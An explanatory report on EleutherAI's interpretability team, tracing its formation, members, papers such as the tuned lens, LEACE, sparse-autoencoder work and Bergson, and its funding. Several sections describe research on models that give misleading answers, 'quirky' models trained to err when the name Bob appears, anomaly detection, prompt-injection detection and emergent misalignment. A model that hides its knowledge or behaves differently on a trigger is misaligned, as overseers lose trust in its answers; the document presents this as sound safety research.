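# EleutherAI's interpretability team: how it formed, who has worked on it and how it fits into EleutherAI

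## What is EleutherAI, and how did it come to have an interpretability team?

EleutherAI is a non-profit institute that studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting one word after another. Its 15 full- and part-time staff work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, mostly on a public Discord server (a chat site divided into topic channels). EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened that server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. The volunteers wanted a model that anyone could download, because OpenAI was giving only selected researchers access to GPT-3.

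They worked up to it in steps. At the end of 2020 they released the Pile, a large collection of text for training models. They released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

These releases mattered to interpretability researchers, who explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings or its training. As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and any information the model extracts from the text has to pass through them. A company that offers its model through a website usually shows users only the output. To read the activations, an outside researcher needs to have the model's parameters on a machine the researcher controls. EleutherAI said it trained large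 models because researchers needed this hands-on access and, in 2020, could get it only by training the models themselves.

To study how a model learns, researchers need more than the finished model. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, along with the order of the training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. One version of the 12-billion-parameter model has 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find roughly when a model began to answer a given question correctly, and can look up the text it had been trained on by then.

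### The institute

By early 2023 EleutherAI was losing people. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, which researched alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. Louis Castricato had started a lab called CarperAI, and Tanishq Abraham had started a medical AI group called MedARC. Many of those who remained had jobs elsewhere. In an announcement on 2 March 2023, EleutherAI said its biggest obstacle was that most contributors could not keep up "cutting-edge AI research on the side" of a forty-hour week. To address this, it formed a non-profit institute funded by donations and grants. More than twenty regular contributors were already working full-time.

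The announcement also described a change in research focus. Other groups had begun to train and release large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to, and its members could turn to the research they had originally wanted the models for. They planned more interpretability and alignment projects for 2023.

Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit were to run the institute. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Biderman as executive director and head of research, Huebner as head of alignment, and Purohit as head of engineering. Leahy stayed on as a board member. Nobody had the title of head of interpretability, which Nora Belrose now holds, and the announcement does not mention her. Twelve days later, she was the first author of an interpretability paper that gave an EleutherAI e-mail address for correspondence.

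Belrose came to this from other kinds of AI research. Her profile at FAR AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, lists two earlier projects. The first, from September 2022, is "imitation", a software package of algorithms that learn a task from demonstrations or from people's preferences. The second, from January 2023, is an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attack works by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing better Go. Neither project involved looking inside a language model, as the two she took up in early 2023 did.

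### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. A model may have information that its users lack and still give a wrong answer when they ask for it. EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, identifies ordinary training as one cause. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. Training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because a model may learn to give answers that raters like but cannot check. A solution to ELK would recover the information without relying on the model's answer.

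EleutherAI's project built on a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had published in 2022, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from pairs of statements, each consisting of a claim and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the claim and p⁻ for the negation. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity small across all pairs:

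$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises doing so. The two terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

The probe doesn't need people to label which statements are true, so their mistakes about the facts can't affect it. But without those labels, nothing in the formula represents truth, so a probe with every answer backwards scores exactly as well as a correct one. In practice, results also varied a good deal between runs, datasets and models.

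In spring 2023 a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the approach more robust. They began with a simpler method related to CCS, also from Burns and colleagues, which subtracts the activations for a claim's negation from those for the claim and looks for the direction in which these differences vary most. The team gave a statistical reason why that direction might be related to truth. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the variances of its two parts minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the parts rise and fall together. The variance is therefore greater when the parts move in opposite directions, so the method favours directions along which a claim scores high when its negation scores low. The team added a term that rewards giving paraphrases of a statement the same score and, where trustworthy labels exist, a term that uses them. They called the result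 VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It finds the best probe with one standard matrix calculation, whereas CCS needs repeated trials.

VINC-S did not help much, and EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful" in its write-up. The team used "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when the name was Alice. The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best versions of VINC-S averaged 0.648 over all layers. A baseline that takes the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements reached 0.63, and the simpler method the team had started from reached 0.611.

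CCS had started from the idea of consistency between a claim and its negation, but over all layers, the term for that consistency made results worse. The effects were all small, and the test fed the probes activations of a kind that the quirky models' special training had not covered, so this hardly refutes the idea. The wider problem of steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise also remains open. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested methods for doing this in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and no technique did reliably well on three realistic difficulties. Fabien Roger, a co-author, had also worked on the code of the EleutherAI project.

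That code outlasted the experiments. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose et al., 2025) describes it as a testbed in which other researchers can train CCS and VINC probes and compare them with ordinary supervised ones. The paper was submitted in December 2023 and published in a journal in October 2025. Six of its 17 authors list EleutherAI as an affiliation. The others include people at Redwood Research, Berkeley, Cambridge and Princeton, and several who give no institution.

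### The tuned lens

The second project went better. A language model passes its activations through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, a final step turns them into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied that final step to the activations of a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This "logit lens" worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. On BLOOM and OPT, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the most recent input word.

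Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, traced much of the trouble to a kind of drift. Different layers may represent the same thing differently, and the final step fits only the format of the last layer. Their remedy was to give each layer a small translator:

1. Take the activations h at some layer of a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed throughout.
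2. Multiply them by a matrix A and add a vector b, both specific to that layer. This converts them into the format of the last layer.
3. Apply the model's own final step to get a probability for every word.
4. Adjust A and b until these probabilities come as close as possible to the ones the full model produces, and repeat for the other layers.

The target in step 4 is the model's eventual prediction, not the word that came next in the text. If the target were the next word, a translator might learn information that isn't in the model, and a researcher could wrongly attribute it to the model.

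In one example, Belrose and colleagues gave the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and recorded the lens's prediction for each successive word at each layer. After "It was the best of times", the predictions were already very confident in the early layers. They took this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the passage, since one would expect it to need more layers to settle on a prediction for an unfamiliar sentence.

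They then ran an experiment that needed checkpoints from during training, which Pythia provides. For each question in 11 sets of multiple-choice tests, they recorded how many layers the model went through before its answer stopped changing, and how far into training it was before its answer stopped changing between checkpoints. In each set, questions that the model learned later also tended to take it more layers, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

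The lens could also help detect prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions. It detected them perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that uses a single middle layer did as well on those five and clearly better on two of the others.

The paper also gives a good idea of who counted as part of EleutherAI in March 2023. Six of its eight authors list EleutherAI as an affiliation, though Belrose also lists FAR AI and Zach Furman also lists Boston University. The other two are Lev McKinney, who was at the University of Toronto and FAR AI, and Jacob Steinhardt, who was at Berkeley. Ecosyste.ms' *tuned-lens*, a copy of the code's documentation, credits the original idea to Igor Ostrovsky and Biderman at EleutherAI, not Belrose, and the code to researchers from EleutherAI and FAR AI.

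Biderman's *tuned-lens Library*, a one-line release note dated 5 February, linked to the code in Belrose's personal account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The code later moved to FAR AI's account. The ELK code is in two accounts, EleutherAI's and that of a group called Cadenza Labs. In these months, "the team" was whoever was working on a project.

### When the team began

EleutherAI has published no founding date for the team, but Belrose's arrival is easier to date. Discord channel identifiers encode when each channel was created, and the ELK channel that Laurito and colleagues link to dates from 1 February 2023. Biderman's release note is dated 5 February without a year, but the year is almost certainly 2023, since the first numbered version of the tuned-lens code is dated 6 March 2023. The tuned lens paper of 14 March is the first firm evidence tying Belrose herself to EleutherAI. She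 was probably taking part by early February, and perhaps earlier, because anyone could join the server and start work without an appointment.

A team led by Belrose formed later, at some point between February 2023 and November 2024. An older web page, EleutherAI's *Interpretability*, lists ELK as the current project and Pythia and the tuned lens as releases, but names no leader. Later in 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant for Belrose to do interpretability research and hire others to assist her. The grant made her the head of a group in practice, whatever her title was, so 2023 is by far the most likely year for the team's formation. The earliest firmly dated use of the title "Head of Interpretability Research" is in the listing for a podcast episode of 17 November 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024), though the title is probably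 older. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now shows a separate Interpretability Team under her.

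## Who has worked on the team, and what did they produce?

In early December 2026, EleutherAI's staff page listed three people on the interpretability team: Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke, Louis Jaburi and others did much of the earlier work. The page gives no joining dates, so the best guide to when someone joined is the first paper on which they listed EleutherAI as their affiliation. Affiliations also help distinguish the team from its outside co-authors, but volunteers may list EleutherAI too.

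### Nora Belrose and concept erasure

After the tuned lens, which reads information in activations, Belrose worked on removing it. In June 2023 Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published *LEACE*, a method of concept erasure, which changes activations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen concept from them. This can stop a classifier from using a person's gender, for example. Researchers can also erase a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes, which helps them find out whether the model relies on it. A probe can't show this, because a model may contain information it never uses.

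LEACE mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LEACE works by making the average activations the same for texts with and without the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. Suppose a model had only two uncorrelated activations, which averaged 3 and 1 for texts about women and 1 and 1 for an equal number of texts about men. LEACE would set the first activation to 2 for every text and leave the second alone. In a real model the activations are correlated, so LEACE first rescales them to remove the correlations, then deletes the direction connected with the concept and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, it deletes at most one direction.

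Despite the guarantee, a more complicated classifier may still find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score may rank texts from the two groups better than chance, because the guarantee concerns a classifier's average loss and not how it ranks texts. EleutherAI also warns about a variant of LEACE that uses the correct label for each text. This variant removes everything a linear classifier could use, but it can make the concept easier for other classifiers to find.

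Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph and Stella Biderman wrote the paper at EleutherAI, though Biderman also listed the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as an affiliation. The outside co-authors were Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University, Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich and Edward Raff of Booz Allen Hamilton. Researchers still use the method, LEACE, which is the main eraser in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026). A newer method, SPLINCE, offers the same guarantee and preserves the relationship between the activations and what the classifier is supposed to predict.

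### Alex Mallen and the "quirky" models

Mallen was at EleutherAI by the end of 2023. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built the models on which EleutherAI tested VINC-S. They wrote 12 sets of true-or-false questions, each with a rule for making plausible mistakes. In the addition set, a model following the rule would accept 25 + 31 = 66 and reject the correct answer, 56, because the rule adds one to the first digit. They trained eight language models on each set, for a total of 96 versions, to follow the rule when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained the name Alice.

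In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on activations from Alice's prompts and applied it to Bob's. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's errors, while one that had found the model's knowledge would stay correct. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe closed 89% of the gap.

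It recovered 75% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. This version is closer to the real problem, in which people can check only the easy answers. On the scale from the VINC-S tests, where guessing scores 0.5, the gap runs from 0.53 to 0.87, so recovering 75% of it means a score just under 0.8.

The best probe was trained on correct labels. CCS, which needs no labels, recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, as its inventors had intended. The experiments support the idea that a model's activations can hold the right answer while its output is wrong, but they give weaker evidence that the answer can be found without labels. Training also taught these models the right answers under Alice's name, which may have made the knowledge easier to find than in a model that had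 learned to mislead in some other way.

The outside co-authors, Madeline Brumley and Julia Kharchenko, were at the University of Washington, where Mallen had studied computer science. Mallen also worked on the team's research on training and on SAEs, and still listed EleutherAI as his affiliation on a paper first released in October 2024. According to MATS's *Alex Mallen*, he is now a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

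### Lucia Quirke, training dynamics and data attribution

Lucia Quirke's online bibliography includes a 2023 paper on how language models learn short word sequences during training. By February 2024 Quirke was at EleutherAI, working on a broader version of the same question. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Quintin Pope and colleagues tested whether networks learn simple statistics of their training data before complicated ones. Of the co-authors, Quirke, Mallen and Brennan Dury were at EleutherAI, and Pope and Xiaoli Fern were at Oregon State University.

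The simplest statistic for a set of photographs, such as photographs of trucks, is the average value of each pixel. The next simplest is how pairs of pixels vary together. The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them throughout training on edited ones. For example, they might change a picture of an aeroplane just enough for its averages and pairwise relationships to match those of trucks. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one kind of classifier assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training, the classifiers made this mistake much less often.

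In text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and so on, and the team proved that the two are mathematically equivalent. They then generated nonsense text with realistic frequencies of single words or pairs and gave it to Pythia models from different stages of training. The models got better at predicting this text until between steps 64 and 256, got worse until about step 1,000, and then improved again. The researchers think the second improvement came from models learning to pick up the pattern from the nonsense text itself. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence is correlational.

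More recently, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released *Bergson*, software for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Retraining the model without an example would show its effect, but doing so for every example in a large dataset would take too much computation. The software offers several ways to estimate the effect from how the model's parameters respond to each example. Other researchers had invented three of these methods, MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, but had not released open-source code for them.

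To compare the methods, Quirke and colleagues took GPT-2, trained it further on Wikipedia text, and repeated this 400 times on different selections of the data. They then measured how closely each method's predictions matched the results:

| Method | How it estimates influence | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
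| EK-FAC | Uses a single checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses a single checkpoint and compresses the data, to handle very large datasets | 0.18 |

MAGIC is far more accurate, but it needs records from throughout training. Most companies that release open-weight models publish only the final version, so outsiders can apply MAGIC only to further training they do themselves on those models.

Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a safety problem. They started with a model from *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI project that had filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and trained it further on text that included some of this material. MAGIC scored every token (a word or piece of a word) by how much it helped the model answer questions about biosecurity. When they retrained without the top-scoring 10% of tokens, the model's loss on those questions (higher is worse)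 rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

The paper came out in June 2026 and gives an EleutherAI e-mail address for Quirke. Of its nine authors, Quirke, Jaburi, Johnston, Paulo, Belrose and Biderman were at EleutherAI, and William Li, Guillaume Martres and Girish Gupta were independent. Quirke's current position is unclear. The December staff page does not list Quirke, but it may be incomplete, since it names 13 people and EleutherAI puts its staff at 15.

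### Gonçalo Paulo and sparse autoencoders

By October 2024, Paulo was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at EleutherAI. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a much larger set. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 that latents are often easier to interpret, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to, and an SAE can have millions.

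Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had language models do this work:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 short excerpts that activate a given latent, and have it write a description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model along with new excerpts, and score the description by how well that model can tell which of them activate the latent.

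One latent was active on "will return", "circle back" and "retreat". Its description covered prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return. The team estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200.

Earlier researchers had scored descriptions by having a model predict how strongly a latent would respond to every token, which takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues introduced five scores that take less. Four measure whether a description separates text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. The fifth changes the latent artificially and checks whether the description matches the effect on the model's output. This helps with latents that are easier to understand by their effects, such as one that makes a model produce words related to reputation but is activated by text that has no simple description.

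Three of the four authors were at EleutherAI, and the fourth, Caden Juang, was at Northwestern University. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have since improved on writing a single description and scoring it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, they used AI agents to propose competing explanations and test them repeatedly, and got better explanations than from a single attempt.

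A readable description doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random numbers each SAE started with. If there were one correct list of features, both SAEs should have found roughly the same one. The researchers paired up the latents to make the two sets as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 by two measures, where 1 means identical.

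Only 42% of latents were shared for a small Pythia model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Any single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable features.

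Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap and adding latents reduced it. An older SAE design was also more consistent, and earlier studies using that design with fewer latents had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2. The drop in overlap as SAEs grew suggests that larger ones may not settle on a definitive list of features, which some researchers had hoped to use to verify that a model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead.

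Paulo has also worked on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate one part of a model's computation. Paulo and others proposed adding a direct connection from a transcoder's input to its output. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen, Paulo and colleagues found that this connection made transcoders imitate their part of GPT-2 more accurately, but generally didn't better explain how the whole model reached its answers. Paulo is still on the team as a member of technical staff.

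### David Johnston and Louis Jaburi

Johnston was at EleutherAI by April 2025 and took up a question left over from the work on quirky models. Mallen and colleagues had also tried anomaly detection, which learns what a model's activations normally look like and flags departures, so it needs no examples of the bad behaviour. Their detector had distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is again guessing.

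In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a much wider variety of detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They concluded that the approach might be useful when the stakes are low but isn't ready for anything more serious. Arkajyoti Chakraborty was at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Johnston, like Paulo, is now a member of technical staff.

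Jaburi has worked on data attribution, particularly for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Attribution methods can't work with "behaving badly" directly because it isn't a quantity. The solution Quirke and colleagues describe is to generate several answers to the same prompt and have another language model score how misaligned each one is. Bergson then uses the scores to trace the behaviour back to the training data.

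In 2025 Jaburi and eight co-authors, including Paulo, Quirke and Belrose, removed the data they had identified in this way. This reduced emergent misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites their paper as a withdrawn conference submission. The withdrawal doesn't show that the result is wrong, but it means the paper did not complete peer review at that conference. Jaburi, like Quirke, listed EleutherAI as an affiliation on the Bergson paper in June 2026 and is missing from the December staff page.

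### From reading activations to tracing training data

In its early projects, the team mostly studied finished models. It tried to read their knowledge, erase concepts from them or, with SAEs, break their activations into understandable parts. Much of the later work examines how training produces a model. EleutherAI turned to this because, according to its *Interpreting Across Time*, most interpretability research treats models as "static objects" although they develop during training. It wanted to understand that development and how the people training a model can encourage or prevent particular behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) similarly studied models' internal mechanisms over the course of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

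The team's doubts about SAEs are consistent with the change, but it hasn't given them as a reason for it. The SAE results gave less reason to expect one complete list of a model's features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, EleutherAI researchers also questioned the usual measure of whether latents are interpretable, because a low score may reflect a poor description of the latent rather than a problem with the latent itself.

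The publication dates don't show a clean switch either. The paper on simple and complex statistics came out eight months before the paper on automatically describing latents. Quirke's bibliography lists *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* in September 2025, eight months after Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

Studying training data has practical appeal because developers can change it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training, far longer than models protected by methods applied after the main training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering isn't enough on its own. The staff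 page now lists the safety of open-weight models among the interpretability team's research areas, alongside behavioural safety and "Interpretability Over Time".

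## Who leads the team, and who pays for it?

Stella Biderman is EleutherAI's executive director, and Belrose runs the interpretability team. Most of EleutherAI's other researchers are on a seven-person natural language processing team, which builds datasets, training software and tests for language models, and helps groups inside and outside the institute use very large computers. The only other people named on the staff page are Aviya Skowron, who leads on policy and ethics, and Celia Ashbaugh, Biderman's assistant.

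Three people were to run the institute in 2023, and only Biderman is still on that page. According to The NonProfit Times, she coordinated the setting up of the non-profit while she was a researcher at Booz Allen Hamilton. Nobody now has Curtis Huebner's old title of head of alignment. In an online forum comment, Biderman described Belrose as "head of interpretability" and herself as "head of everything".

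Biderman was the first author of the paper that introduced Pythia, a set of models the team used in its work on the tuned lens, on simple statistics and on SAEs. She helped originate the tuned lens and co-authored the LEACE and Bergson papers. She also raises money, and she argued for more funding for open AI research in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum.

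Belrose probably chooses most of the team's topics and members, while Biderman joins some projects. Belrose co-wrote the team's main papers, from the tuned lens to Bergson, including those on quirky models, SAEs and anomaly detection, which Biderman did not co-write. The team's largest documented grant also pays for Belrose to hire people. Author lists are only indirect evidence of who makes these choices, though, and EleutherAI does not say on its public pages who approves the team's projects, budget or appointments.

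### Interpretability research outside the team

Some of EleutherAI's interpretability research has involved Biderman but not Belrose. In 2024 Biderman and Curt Tigges, also at EleutherAI, studied how a model's internal mechanisms change during training with Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Qinan Yu of Brown University. Developers often keep training a model after its main training, so findings about its mechanisms at the end of main training might no longer apply to the version people use.

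Tigges and colleagues studied circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole model. One of their four tasks was to supply the last word of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink. The right answer is Mary. They found each circuit in three steps:

1. Write an altered prompt with a different answer. In this case Mary gives the drink, so the answer is John.
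2. For every connection in the model, estimate how much worse the model would do on the original prompt if that connection carried activations from the altered one.
3. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects, using as few as possible while still reaching at least 80% of the full model's performance.

They repeated this at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

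Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after training on about the same amount of text. For the two tasks studied most closely, the attention heads involved, which move information from one word to another, appeared at around the same time as the ability. Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept solving the task in the same way. Some heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and others copied the remaining name.

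This suggests that researchers can learn something about a large model from a small one, or about later checkpoints from earlier ones, which would save a lot of computing. But Tigges and colleagues followed the steps through training for only one task, the sentences about John and Mary, so the evidence that the method stays the same comes from that task alone. All four tasks were easy enough for small models. A harder task might have several possible solutions, and a model could switch between them.

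None of the four authors is on the interpretability team today. Tigges is not on the staff page, and it is unclear whether Belrose's team included Tigges in 2024. When the institute launched, Shivanshu Purohit, then the chief engineer, told The NonProfit Times by e-mail that EleutherAI's focus at the time included analysing models as they train. EleutherAI's *Independent AI Research, Done in the Open* still presents "Interpretability Over Time" as a focus of the whole institute, although the staff page lists it under Belrose's team.

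### Safety research

The staff page also lists two areas of safety research for the team. One is behavioural safety. EleutherAI describes this as working out whether a model is answering from its own knowledge or giving the answer that training has taught it is safe or will be rewarded. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Belrose and others took up in 2023.

The other area, open-weight safety, fits less well. EleutherAI's best-known work on it is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), the study of filtering biological-threat material out of training data. Three of the ten authors (Kyle O'Brien, Quentin Anthony and Biderman) were at EleutherAI, and the other seven were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

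Biderman had the original idea. O'Brien led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of the UK institute led the experiments with other safeguards and the attempts to break them. Anthony is on the NLP team, and O'Brien is not on the current staff page. Belrose appears only in the acknowledgments, for helpful discussions.

The paper came out in August 2025, so Belrose's team may have done more work on this subject since then. The team has at least used one of the models, in the Bergson experiment on biosecurity. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could study how a model that never learned something differs internally from one whose developers tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards.

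### The grant for Belrose's research

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years to support Belrose's research and hiring. Biderman wrote in a forum comment that the grant was $2.6 million over three years. The exact total averages about $661,000 a year over four years, or $881,000 over three. The funder's description is more reliable on the terms, since Biderman was mentioning the grant in passing.

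The length matters because a three-year grant might be ending about now. The funder's description has no award date, but Biderman's comment helps to date the grant. She wrote that the discussions with Open Philanthropy covered SAE research that had moved to EleutherAI's Discord server "back in June", which must mean June 2023, since the resulting paper came out that September. They also covered the work on quirky models, which the team published that December. The grant therefore most likely dates from late 2023, and a four-year grant would end in late 2027.

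Biderman remembered the process as "really pleasant" and very easy. She and Belrose talked to the funder about the tuned lens, the quirky models and the SAE paper, for which EleutherAI had provided computing power. They spent about half an hour on their research agenda and another half hour on what they wanted to do next. Some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that the two organisations had interests in common.

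The grant gives Belrose unusual independence for the head of a three-person team. EleutherAI receives the money, so Biderman presumably has to answer for how the institute spends it, but she can't simply move it to the NLP team when priorities change. Split among the three current members alone, the grant would provide about $220,000 a year each, including overheads and any computing it had to cover. The arrangement also makes the team dependent on Belrose. The published description doesn't specify what would happen to the money if she left, and her colleagues could lose their budget.

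### An earlier refusal

Connor Leahy had earlier applied on EleutherAI's behalf to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. In the same forum discussion, someone involved in the fund's decision recalled that the fund had rejected the application because EleutherAI's work seemed to be mostly capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The fund had told Leahy it would be interested in paying for alignment research by some of the same people.

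According to this account, Leahy instead told people around EleutherAI that Open Philanthropy had refused the money because it did not fund "pre-paradigmatic" alignment research, meaning research in a field that has not yet settled on its basic questions and methods. The person from the fund objected that Open Philanthropy had never considered an application from EleutherAI. They said its only connection with the decision was that one of its employees, who was also a member of the fund, had helped evaluate the application to the fund.

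This is the fund's account of what Leahy said, so we can't be sure from it what he had understood or meant. Biderman's experience somewhat supports the fund's version, because she noticed no objection at Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI or to pre-paradigmatic research. But her discussions came later and concerned a different proposal, so they are weak evidence about the first proposal.

The disagreement about capabilities research is more substantial. EleutherAI had argued that safety researchers needed large models they could examine themselves, and its interpretability team later used Pythia this way. But anyone can also use an open model to build more powerful systems, and a funder could reasonably worry about that even if EleutherAI's intentions were good. The later grant avoided the problem by funding Belrose's interpretability research rather than model training in general, which was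 close to what the Long-Term Future Fund had said it would consider.

### Money and computing for the institute

The other known donors supported EleutherAI as a whole. TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* names five backers at the launch in March 2023:

- Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models
- Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion
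- Lambda Labs, which rents out computing power for AI
- Canva, which makes graphic design software
- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub

The Decoder also lists CoreWeave, another company that rents out computing power. Several of these companies had a business interest in openly available models, which bring users to model-sharing sites and customers to computing providers. Some of their money may have paid for interpretability, since EleutherAI was planning more such projects that year, but there is no sign that any of these donors gave money specifically for Belrose's team.

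The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, from February 2025, also names Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, as backers of the institute. It reports that AI companies had poached some of EleutherAI's staff. Losing even one person would badly affect a team of three, especially if that person was the one named in its grant.

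There is little in the tax records about how the institute divides its money. Holdings, a company that sells accounting services to non-profits, has a profile titled *Eleutherai Institute* that dates the institute's tax-exempt ruling to November 2023. It lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 for an unstated year. The profile has no data from the institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that US charities file.

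If $2.8 million is a typical year's revenue for the institute, Belrose's grant averages almost a quarter of that per year. But charities sometimes record a multi-year grant as revenue all at once. If EleutherAI did that in the year the profile covers, the grant would make up nearly all of the $2.8 million, and revenue in other years could be much lower.

A good deal of EleutherAI's support has come as computing power. EleutherAI's *Year One* describes a deal made in its first year, in which CoreWeave provided GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and no money changed hands. Biderman told the Senate forum about a US government grant of supercomputer time that EleutherAI held with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets. Donated computing time may not be counted in the institute's revenue, so the revenue figure probably understates its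 resources.

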